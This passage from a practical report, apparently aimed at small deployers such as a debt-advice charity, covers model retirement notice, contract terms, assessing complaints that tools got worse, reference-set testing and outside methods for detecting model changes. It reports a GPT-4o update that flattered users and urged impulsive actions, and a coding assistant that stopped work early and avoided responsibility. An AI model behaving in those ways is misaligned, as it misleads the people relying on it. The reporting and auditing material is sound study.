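A high score on the Index is a poor guide to how well a company documents updates. AI21 Labs was among the top three companies on the Index, with 66 points, but second from last on the Scorecard. OpenAI led the Scorecard but ranked fifth among the six companies that the Index has scored in all three editions. The two projects collected their evidence at different times, which may explain part of the difference. A deployer comparing providers should look at the findings on versions and changelogs rather than the overall scores.

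### Notice periods in policy and in practice

A vendor that relies on a provider's model can pass on only as much warning as it receives. Facchini examined the public documentation and terms of five providers and the host Together AI as they stood on October 29, 2026. The table shows the minimum notice that four of the providers and Together AI say they give before retiring or removing a model, and what happened in one case for each.

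| Provider or host | Stated minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialized models; about 2 weeks for previews | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models; 1 month for others | mistral-large-2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | claude-fable-5-1: still active; retirement no earlier than September 1, 2027 |
| Google | None for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | gemini-2.0-flash: 3.5 months |
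| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: documentation gives only the removal date |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave less notice than their policies set out, about three months in each case. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on January 14, 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not give a reason. Mistral announced on February 27, 2026, that it would retire mistral-large-2411, and did so on May 31.

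Facchini could compare policy with practice only in these two cases, so they don't show how often providers fall short of their policies. Google, which promises no minimum notice for stable models, gave slightly more notice than either company. A small deployer should probably plan on three months at most, and less if the vendor uses a host such as Together AI. If the vendor takes two of those months to choose and set up a replacement, the charity has one month left to test it.

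Notice of retirement covers only one kind of change. Mistral warns that changes can affect customers without notice if they use an alias. A model can also become unavailable without being retired, as Anthropic's Fable line did from June 12 to July 1, 2026. A deployer needs a fallback it can start using the same day, however long the provider's notice period is.

The provider can also edit most of these promises, because they appear in its documentation, not its contracts. Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice, for example, is not part of its commercial terms. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model, and every company reserved the right to change or discontinue its service. Google's terms allow it to discontinue any API at any time without liability. OpenAI's allow a customer to leave if OpenAI materially reduces what the service can do. Mistral's terms come closest to guaranteeing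 notice. They promise reasonable warning before Mistral discontinues a service, but they don't specify a number of days.

One person classified the documents, with help from a language model, so this analysis has the same weakness as the Scorecard. It also covers only public terms, and large customers may have negotiated better ones. Such terms would normally bind only the provider and the vendor, so the charity needs its own promises from the vendor.

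### Contract terms worth asking for

A version record is probably the easiest term to get, because the vendor's software already receives much of the information. The vendor would save the model name and any version code that the API returns, along with the version of its own instructions, and let the deployer download them. The contract should specify how long the vendor keeps the record, since a mistake in a debt-advice letter may go unnoticed for months.

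The notice term should separate the vendor's own changes from the provider's. A vendor can reasonably promise 14 days' warning before it rewrites its instructions or changes its document search. It can't honestly promise 60 days' warning of a change to the model if its host may give it only three. For model changes, the charity should ask the vendor to forward every notice within two working days, to an address that more than one person reads. An exception for urgent security fixes is fair if the vendor reports them the same day.

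A right to delay would let the charity stay on the old version for perhaps 30 days while it tests the new one. This is harder to get because the vendor may have to run two versions at once, and many vendors keep all their customers on the same one. The right also ends when the provider switches off the old model. The vendor may more readily agree to a weaker right, which gives the charity early access to the new version and moves it in the last group of customers.

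The right to leave matters most when the other terms fail. The charity should be able to end the contract without a penalty if a change makes the tool unsuitable for its work, recover prepaid fees and take its data with it. The contract should define "unsuitable" as something the charity can demonstrate, such as the tool failing an agreed set of test cases. Otherwise the two sides could spend months arguing about whether the letters have got worse. If OpenAI's terms let the vendor leave after a material reduction in the service, the charity can reasonably ask the vendor for the same right.

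Nobody seems to have measured how often small buyers get such terms. The Gemini case is discouraging. The developer of the app for survivors reported that the redirect happened after several meetings with Google staff, while they were arranging a contract worth five figures a month. A 40-person charity has almost no chance of changing a provider's terms. It has a better chance with a small vendor, for which 40 users may be a significant account, but little chance with a large software company that sells at a fixed price on its website. Several charities or schools could negotiate as a group, perhaps through a membership body.

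A charity that can't negotiate can still choose how long to commit. Paying monthly usually costs more than paying for a year in advance, but it lets the charity leave within weeks without having to prove that anything changed.

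## Judging complaints that a tool has got worse

The charity's procedure starts when an adviser notices something odd, and the operations manager then decides whether the adviser is right. Complaints have a poor reputation as evidence, because people claim online that a model has got worse within days of almost every release, often without giving an example. In several cases, though, the company behind the tool investigated and published its findings, so it is possible to check what the users got right.

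### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

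The update's results generally looked good in both OpenAI's offline evaluations and its A/B tests. Offline evaluations put fixed sets of questions to a model before release. In A/B tests, a small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and habits with other users'. But none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the A/B tests liked it.

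User approval had also helped cause the fault. The update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. People often like being agreed with, so testing which reply they prefer can reward sycophancy. A debt-advice charity could make the same mistake by treating an empty complaints log as a sign that its tool is working well. Advisers may be glad to approve warmer drafts, and a client wrongly told that a court letter can wait has no reason to complain until bailiffs arrive.

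OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it, and later conceded that its release notes contained too little about the changes. Users who felt that ChatGPT was behaving differently therefore had no announcement to check their impressions against, but they were right, and OpenAI agreed within three days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the same fault could last for months in a tool with only 40 users.

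### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic took much longer to confirm complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant, which reads and edits the files in a software project. Users began reporting worse results in early March 2026. The company published its explanation in late April, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and traced the reports to three changes:

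| Change | Start | End | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Anyone who kept the default |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | People who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| A new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its replies short | April 16 | April 20 | Potentially everyone, but the effect was small |

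A developer who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have had no trouble until April 16. A colleague who left sessions idle over long lunches in the middle of a task might have found the assistant forgetful and repetitive from March 26 to April 10, then fine again. On a forum, their accounts would seem to contradict each other. Anthropic started looking into the reports in early March but at first found them hard to tell apart from the normal variation in feedback.

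Anthropic's own tests did not settle the matter either. They had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster, and Anthropic had accepted that trade and explained it to users in a dialog box. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and when staff tried to reproduce it, an unrelated change to how the model's reasoning was displayed suppressed it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

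Anthropic had tested the instruction about short replies for several weeks without seeing a regression. During the investigation, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both of the models they tested, and Anthropic removed the instruction. If 3% means three more failures in every hundred tasks, no single developer could have reliably noticed the drop in the four days the instruction was in place, so some of the people who complained that week were probably right by luck.

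One user had detailed evidence for her complaint. Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 session files from Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three*. The files contained 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). Over time, Claude had gone from studying the code before changing it to changing it straight away. It read code an average of 6.6 times before an edit in the earlier period and 2 times in the later one, according to figures from The Register relayed by Claw Times. Laurenzo's team also ran a script to detect when Claude stopped early or avoided responsibility for a problem. The script found no cases before March 8, then an average of ten a day until the end of the month.

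Anthropic had lowered the default effort four days before March 8, so the symptom and date in Laurenzo's records were about right. The explanation was less accurate. The complaint's title attributed the problem to February updates, one of which had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied in a Hacker News thread, *Issue*, that this update changed only the display, not the amount of thinking. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's report does not confirm every claim in the analysis, though the symptoms match closely. The data came from one group doing unusually demanding work, so they can't show how many other users had the problem.

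Fortune (2026) reported that users complained of feeling "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, and that several said they had canceled their subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, accepted that the complaints had come from real problems, but pointed out that all three faults were in the software around the models, not in the models themselves.

This kind of misplaced blame seems to be common. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and gave it 50 programming tasks through each of 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, another coding assistant. The later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens, the small units of text by which providers usually charge. The researchers linked drops in quality to specific edits in the assistant's code, all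 of which had passed the project's automated checks. Fifty tasks are too few to reveal small differences between releases. It helps deployers to record the version of the vendor's software as well as the name of the model.

Complaints can also outlast the fault. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that people on X and Reddit were still saying in May that Claude had got worse, weeks after the April fixes. Perhaps other faults remained, or people had stopped trusting the tool and were noticing errors they would once have overlooked. So staff opinion alone is a poor test of whether a vendor's fix has worked.

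### Faults that affect only some requests

Anthropic had a similar problem the previous year, when users reported in August and early September 2025 that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that the problem first looked like normal variation but came from three bugs in the systems that serve the models. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, which made the bugs harder to find. In the worst hour, the problem affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on September 12 that it had found the causes, and it closed the incident five days later.

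Some users suspected Anthropic of saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. Anthropic denied this in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025): "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders cannot verify the denial, but users who said only that the answers had got worse were right either way.

A few good reruns are not enough to dismiss a colleague's report of a bad result. Suppose an adviser reports a bad draft, and the manager enters the same email five times and gets five good ones. If each request has an independent 16% chance of hitting the fault, the probability of five good drafts in a row is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. The manager would need 18 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The 16% rate was the peak, so at other times the manager would have needed more attempts.

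### Complaints without a confirmed cause

Investigations don't always find a clear cause. After OpenAI released the model gpt-5-codex in September 2025, more and more users complained that Codex, its coding agent, was performing worse. OpenAI assigned a team of engineers to investigate, moved all its staff to the same setup as its customers and began sorting through more than 100 reports a day. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the team's account, reports that they found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

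OpenAI found several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the company stopped using it. A bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People had also changed how they used Codex. They were connecting more outside tools to it, and a growing share of sessions involved compaction, in which the software replaces the conversation so far with a summary to free up space. Tests confirmed that quality fell with each compaction.

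Even this investigation missed a fault, which a user called johnzfitch describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. The fault had been in Codex since October 1, 2025, in a security step that ran each time the program started. On January 8, 2026, johnzfitch sent OpenAI the cause, measurements and a way to reproduce the fault, and a fix followed the next day. It isn't clear how many of the autumn's complaints this fault explains. But when a vendor reports that it has found no cause, the deployer should not assume there is no fault.

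The complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are even harder to judge. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a technology outlet's post on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网), reported that praise for the new model had turned into complaints within days. Chinese-speaking users seemed worst affected, and many suspected that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. Over the summer, users had made similar complaints about its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including that its High reasoning setting was not taking effect.

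On September 15, OpenAI released a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex software. Some users said it helped but did not fix the problem. That would fit a software fault that OpenAI had partly corrected, but users may also have reported an improvement because they expected one after updating. The post suggests a shortage of computing power as the cause but offers no evidence. OpenAI does not appear to have published a cause.

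The suspicion has some basis, since OpenAI had already cut the thinking time in one ChatGPT setting by mistake and left it that way for 25 days. But according to the post itself, complaints like these follow the release of every new model. If they appear whether or not anything is wrong, they are weak evidence about any one release. A deployer using GPT-6 Astra that month had good reason to review its own records, but not to pause a tool because of forum posts alone.

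### Changed behavior and lost ability

People were having the same argument in 2023, when many users were convinced that GPT-4 had declined and OpenAI denied having made it worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with these results for GPT-4:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
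|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84% | 51% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writing code that works after the removal of any extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Giving an opinion in reply to a survey question | 98% | 22% |
| Answering questions that require several searches | 1% | 38% |
| Answering questions from a US medical licensing exam | 87% | 82% |

The two rows about code describe the same answers. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running in the automatic test, but the code itself was better than in March. A company that fed the output straight into other software would have seen much worse results, even though a programmer who copied the code out by hand would have found it improved.

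The result on prime numbers got the most criticism. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that every number in the original test was prime. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the guess had changed.

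Chen and colleagues' later version of the test, which produced the figures in the table, had equal numbers of primes and non-primes and still showed a large drop. This result may be compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew their non-primes at random, and about two-thirds of such numbers end in an even digit or a 5. A model that checked only the last digit and otherwise guessed "prime" would score about 84% on the mixed test, the same as the March version. That may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, it would mean that GPT-4 had lost a simple shortcut rather than mathematical ability.

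Narayanan and Kapoor's broader objection was that behavior differs from capability. A model gets its abilities from its long initial training, and the cheaper training that follows affects which of them it displays. An ability that seems to have disappeared may still be there but need a different prompt. They accepted that this is little comfort to someone whose work has stopped. For a deployer, the distinction matters mainly when choosing a remedy, because a vendor may be able to restore the old behavior by rewriting the model's instructions, without returning to the old model.

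The study also shows why "worse" means little unless the task is specified. James Zou, one of its authors, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. GPT-4's score on the medical questions fell by about four points, but 12% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. A doctor who asked one of the questions it newly got wrong would have had a valid complaint, even though the tool was otherwise almost as good as before.

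### Other explanations for a bad week

A tool can also seem worse because its deployer has edited a template, changed a setting or added an out-of-date document to the folder the tool searches. These changes are the easiest to rule out, as long as someone keeps a record of them.

Staff may also be giving the tool harder work. Once it has handled simple emails well for a few months, people start trusting it with complicated ones, and the share of bad drafts rises even though the tool has not changed. The Codex team saw something similar as its users' setups became more complex.

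People may also complain because a tool's novelty has faded. In July 2023, Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that people were noticing flaws they had at first overlooked than that GPT-4 had declined. Willison was guessing, because OpenAI published so little about its changes, and criticized that too. Three years later, Willison accepted the complaints about Claude Code after Anthropic had published dates and causes. An organization can check for fading novelty by rereading drafts from the tool's first month. If they contain the flaws that annoy people now, the tool probably hasn't changed.

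Even a tool that hasn't changed will produce more bad drafts on some days than on others. Chen and colleagues put the same opinion questions to the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, and between 3% and 7% of the answers differed. If 5% of the charity's drafts are clumsy in a normal week and it produces 60 drafts a day, advisers will see three clumsy ones a day on average, but six or more on about one working day in thirteen, purely by chance. The tool will seem broken to an adviser who gets four of them in one morning.

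Finally, an adviser who reads online that a model has got worse will look for mistakes and find some, since every tool makes them. Complaints from several people repeating the same post are not independent evidence that the model has changed.

### A triage procedure

The manager can sort most complaints in a few minutes each, using the log. If a client could come to harm, the manager should restrict the tool first and sort the complaints afterward. A single complaint with saved messages can justify switching a tool off, as it did with Tessa, a chatbot run by an American eating-disorder charity. For everything else:

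1. Date the onset. Find the last good result and the first bad one for this kind of task. Compare those dates with the vendor's version record, the provider's release notes and the charity's own changes.
2. Compare the same task before and after. A court letter from this week should be set beside a court letter from last month, not beside a general memory of how good the tool used to be.
3. Count independent reporters. Ask each person when they first noticed the problem and whether anyone had already mentioned it to them.
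4. Try to reproduce it. Enter a saved request again in a new conversation, at least ten times, with the same settings, and count the bad results.

The last step usually provides the best evidence. If a request produced a good draft in October and now mostly produces bad ones, harder work and fading novelty can't be the reason. A saved example is also the most useful thing to send to the vendor. Anthropic said that people who used its feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples" allowed it to find and fix the faults in Claude Code. But as the 16% figure shows, a fault that does not reappear in ten attempts may still be real.

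In the second step, the manager must compare the tool's original drafts rather than the versions advisers sent, because advisers correct mistakes before the client sees them. This is only possible if the charity keeps some of those drafts.

### Ten complaints at the charity

Suppose that the debt-advice charity's log fills up in one week with these entries about its inbox assistant:

| | Complaint | What the manager finds |
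|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuesday: a draft about a court claim leaves out the deadline | The adviser saved the email and the draft |
| 2 | Wednesday: another draft has no court deadline | The adviser works from home and had not heard of the first case; draft saved |
| 3 | Wednesday: "I've had that too" | The adviser heard about it in a meeting and has no example |
| 4 | Thursday: a draft tells a client to answer the court "soon" | A third adviser, in another office, noticed it alone; draft saved |
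| 5 | "It's useless now, everyone online says so" | No date or example; the adviser's recent drafts look normal |
| 6 | Drafts have sounded stiff since Monday | The manager changed the tone setting on Monday |
| 7 | Wrong advice to the owner of a failed business | Nobody had used the tool for business debts before |
| 8 | One draft repeats a paragraph | Ten reruns produce no repetition |
| 9 | "It used to be much sharper" | Drafts from the adviser's first month have the same faults |
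| 10 | Replies in Polish have become curt | Only one adviser reads Polish, and nobody kept the older drafts |

Complaints 1, 2 and 4 belong together because three people separately noticed the same fault, in the same kind of email, within three days. The manager finds 14 saved drafts about court claims from the previous two weeks, and all of them include the deadline. The manager then enters one of those older emails ten times, and six of the new drafts omit the deadline.

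The manager changed the tone setting the day before the trouble started, so the charity may have caused the problem itself. A more formal tone should not remove a deadline, but it might. The manager changes the setting back and tries the same email ten more times. If all ten drafts had included the deadline, the cause would probably have been the charity's own change. Five still leave it out, which is good evidence that something changed on the vendor's side, though it doesn't show what. The manager sends the vendor the dates, the email with the client's details removed, and examples of good and bad drafts. A larger test on a reference set can show how far the problem extends.

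Complaint 3 doesn't add to the count, but that adviser's court letters from the week still need checking. The manager can close complaints 5, 8 and 9 but should leave them in the log in case similar ones follow. The new tone setting explains complaint 6. Complaint 7 is not evidence of a change, but it is serious because the tool may never have handled business debts well. The advisers should stop using the tool for business debts.

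Complaint 10 has to stay open. Only one person at the charity reads Polish, so a complaint about Polish replies can never have three independent reporters, and a manager who only counted reporters would always dismiss it. The manager can ask the adviser to save the next ten Polish drafts unedited, along with the emails they answer, and to look in old messages to colleagues for any drafts from before the change.

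## Testing for a change from outside

The charity's manager reran one old email and found that the inbox assistant now often leaves out court deadlines. That is reason enough to restrict the tool, but the manager can't tell from one email how the assistant handles everything else, or whether the model itself has changed. Whether the model has changed is a separate question, because some model changes are harmless and tools can also get worse for other reasons. Detecting a model change takes specialist methods, but the charity can use a spreadsheet and some patience to find out whether the tool has got worse at its work. That answer is more useful to most deployers.

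### Building a reference set

A reference set is a fixed collection of the deployer's own cases with agreed good answers. The charity could build one in five steps:

1. Choose real cases. The manager picks 200 client emails from the past year and replaces the personal details. Most should be ordinary, but the risky and rare kinds need enough examples to show a pattern, perhaps 40 emails about court claims and 20 in Polish.
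2. Agree good answers. Two advisers separately list the three or four points that a good reply to each email must contain, then settle their differences. They don't need to write a model letter, because many different letters can be right.
3. Mark the errors that must never occur, such as a wrong or missing court deadline, an invented phone number or advice to ignore a bailiff.
4. Save the outputs. An adviser enters each email in the tool exactly as staff normally would, so that the test covers the vendor's instructions and filters as well as the model. The charity keeps every draft with its date, the settings and any version code.
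5. Run the whole set twice before any update. The differences between the two runs show how much the tool varies when nothing has changed.

Marking is most of the work. Marking 200 drafts at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours, which several advisers can share. They should mark old and new drafts mixed together, without knowing which version wrote each one, because someone who expects the new version to be worse will mark it more harshly.

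The manager should update any dates in the emails before each run. Otherwise, if a client wrote in November that a reply to the court was due in two weeks, the assistant may sensibly answer in February that the deadline has passed. When the law changes, the agreed answers also need updating, and the advisers should re-mark the saved drafts against the new answers.

To check fairness, the test can include a few emails twice with only the client's name changed. Facchini found that the replacements for retired models still favored founders from elite universities, but to a different degree and in a different form. A fairness test on the old model therefore reveals little about the size of the problem in the new one.

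The charity should choose its test emails first and then take its "before" results from a fresh run. The set must not consist only of emails the assistant once answered well. Some of those answers were lucky, so a few will be wrong on a second attempt, and no others can improve to offset them. The tool will then seem to have declined even if nothing has changed.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how much the normal variation matters. Cacioli put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two versions of the open model Llama, ten times each, and checked how well a single run of each version identified the questions on which the model had really changed. The single runs missed 179 of these 425 questions. Of the 329 questions they flagged as changed, 83 were within the normal variation. Two or three runs of each question would have been enough for fairly repeatable results. These were small models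 answering exam questions, but the advice to repeat runs applies here too. If the charity can afford it, it should run each email through the tool three times and record the majority result.

### Comparing results before and after

Suppose that the two runs before the update agree closely. Each gets 180 of the 200 emails right, and only ten results differ between them, five in each direction. The vendor then announces a new model, and the charity runs the set again:

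| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The assistant's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 84%. To judge whether that could be chance, the charity can use McNemar's exact test, which counts only the 28 of the 200 emails whose result changed. If the update had made the tool neither better nor worse overall, each of those changes would have been as likely to be an improvement as a decline. In fact, 20 were declines and 8 were improvements. The test calculates the probability that 28 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, in either direction.

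The answer, called the two-sided p-value, is about 0.036, or 3.6%. Any common spreadsheet can calculate it from the smaller count and the total with the formula =2*BINOM.DIST(8,28,0.5,TRUE). Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

A more familiar test would compare 180 out of 200 with 168 out of 200 as if they came from two unrelated batches of emails. That gives a p-value of about 0.07, which many people would dismiss as chance. This test is weaker because it has to allow for the possibility that one batch contained harder emails. The charity used the same emails both times, so it can ignore that possibility, but only if it recorded the result for each email and not just the totals.

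A small test can easily miss a real decline. If the charity had tested 50 emails and found the same rates, five answers would have got worse and two better, and p would be about 0.45. If an update makes 10% of answers worse and 4% better, a test with 50 emails will give a p-value below 0.05 only about one time in ten, and a test with 200 emails only a little more than half the time. A p-value above 0.05 from a small set is therefore weak evidence that a tool is fine, and a poor reason by itself to switch a paused tool back on.

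A manager who dislikes formulas can use this table instead:

| Answers that got better | Answers that must have got worse for p to fall below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 20 |

The charity's result is only just below the 0.05 threshold. With 19 declines instead of 20, p would have been slightly above it, and one email is not a good reason to treat the tool very differently. The p-value is also not the probability that the tool is unchanged. A charity that runs the test every week will get a false alarm perhaps once or twice a year, so it should repeat the run before acting on a borderline result. The calculation also assumes that the cases are separate, but twenty nearly identical emails about the same court form are closer to one case than to twenty.

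None of this applies to errors that must never occur. If the new version tells even one client to ignore a bailiff, the manager should restrict the tool, whatever the p-value.

Facchini argues that organizations should repeat their tests when the model changes rather than at fixed intervals. That works for changes the charity hears about. To catch unannounced updates, it also needs to test on a schedule, perhaps with ten high-risk emails every week and the full set every three months.

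### Why a more accurate tool can lead to worse work

The totals can hide a problem that matters to the people using the tool. If the update had fixed all 20 emails that the assistant used to get wrong, but made it fail on 20 that it used to get right, the assistant would have scored 180 out of 200 both times. McNemar's test would have found no difference, even though the assistant was now failing on 20 emails that the advisers had learned to trust it with.

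*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) measures this with a compatibility score: of the cases the old version got right, the share that the new version also gets right. The charity's score is 160 out of 180, or 89%. A score of 100% means the update introduced no new errors.

In the researchers' example, a doctor uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to the hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The new version is better on average, but the doctor will now accept wrong advice about elderly patients because the old version's advice about them was safe to follow.

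Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game. Online workers judged whether 150 box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They earned four cents for accepting correct advice and lost sixteen for accepting a mistake. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting all of Marvin's advice would have earned nothing on average, so workers had to learn when it was wrong to make money, for example on blue squares.

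Halfway through the game, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for some players. These players earned more when the new Marvin made no new kinds of mistake. But if it made mistakes in new places, they did worse than players whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

The task was artificial, and the players found out after every object whether they had been right. An adviser may not find out for weeks, if ever, that a letter was wrong, so relearning could well take longer in real work. But advisers know something about debt and can spot some errors themselves, whereas the players had no way to become experts in the game.

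The researchers also found that ordinary training does little to prevent new errors. They trained one simple model on 200 hospital records and another on 5,000 to predict which patients would die in the hospital. The second was clearly better overall, but it was right in only 40% of the cases the first had predicted correctly. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) later fitted that penalty to individual users, and the gains ranged from about 4% for some to about 60% for one. Both remedies are for developers, since the charity can't retrain the model.

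In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) later found the same pattern in updates to several families of open language models. In one example, an older version of Qwen correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence in the new answer, that would predict which correct answers an update would turn wrong. The best sign depended on the task and the update, and most signs required access to the model's inner workings. A deployer therefore has no general shortcut for finding new errors and has to test the new version on its own kinds of work.

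Returning to the old model may not avoid the problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether a document answers a search. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 made 6.7% of previously correct judgments wrong, and moving back made 21.8% wrong. Staff who are used to the newer version could therefore find a rollback more disruptive than the upgrade was. The study used two differently worded prompts, and one led to many more new errors than the other.

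New errors can also come from the software that finds documents for the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures how often answers go from right to wrong when a developer replaces that software. If the charity's assistant searches a folder of guidance, the reference set should include emails that can't be answered without that guidance.

The most useful result of the charity's test may be the list of 20 emails whose replies got worse. If 14 of them concern court claims, the manager can tell advisers to write those replies themselves and keep using the tool for the rest. Bansal and colleagues' game suggests that people adapt to a changed tool once they know where its new weaknesses are, and the list shows advisers those weaknesses so they don't have to learn of them from clients.

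### Detecting a change in the model

Specialists have developed several ways to tell from outside whether a model has changed. The tester sends the model the same requests at different times and compares the replies statistically, without judging their quality.

#### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two batches of replies to the same requests. One batch comes from the service under test. The other comes from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same service at an earlier date. The method scores the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same character, then combines the scores:

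distance = average similarity between two old replies + average similarity between two new replies − 2 × average similarity between an old reply and a new one

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. To find out whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester pools all the replies, splits them at random many times and counts how often a split produces a distance at least as large.

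In simulations with 25 requests and ten replies to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of catching alterations such as lower-precision weights. It was less reliable at detecting the mildest loss of precision. The researchers then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each a single model served by a single company. All were supposed to be running Meta's open Llama models, but 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

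The method needs only the text of the replies, so in principle someone could use it on a vendor's finished tool. It also needs a trustworthy batch of replies for comparison, and an old batch can be misleading. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested three models on four dates about two weeks apart and found that the difference between their low and high reasoning settings varied, even though the settings stayed the same. An old batch can still show whether the charity's tool has changed since October. But if the charity suspects its vendor of secretly using a cheaper model, someone should test the vendor's tool and the provider's own service on the same day. Otherwise the charity may blame the vendor for a change the provider made.

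A passing result also has limits, because the test covers only the requests that the tester sent. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing to check resellers that claimed to offer well-known models, and it warns against treating a pass as proof that a service is using the right model.

A simpler, related method compares features of the text, such as emotional tone or the range of words. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) distinguished several older OpenAI models this way, using thousands of made-up reviews and news stories. Different models are easier to tell apart than two versions of the same one, but the charity could still use the idea by recording the length of every draft in a spreadsheet. A sudden drop in the average would be a reason to run the reference set.

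#### Tracking token probabilities

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Some APIs report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, as logarithms. These values contain far more information than the chosen token alone, because a small change to the model can move a probability from 61% to 58% without changing the text.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for detecting changes by sending a model the letter "x", asking for one token in return and recording the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because requests from different users share hardware. The researchers therefore average the probabilities from several replies before and after a given moment, and test whether the two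 averages differ by more than this normal variation. In controlled trials, the method could detect a single step of additional training.

The researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or slightly fewer than one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies serve. The researchers found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody has confirmed the 37. They asked several companies about some earlier suspected changes, and two did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

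Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned probabilities. The method also checks only the first token, so it could miss a change that makes replies end sooner. A provider could recognize the test and answer it from a stored copy. Testers can also lose access. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began rejecting one-token requests sent through OpenRouter, though they still accepted them through OpenAI's own API.

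#### Using inputs on which the model is nearly undecided

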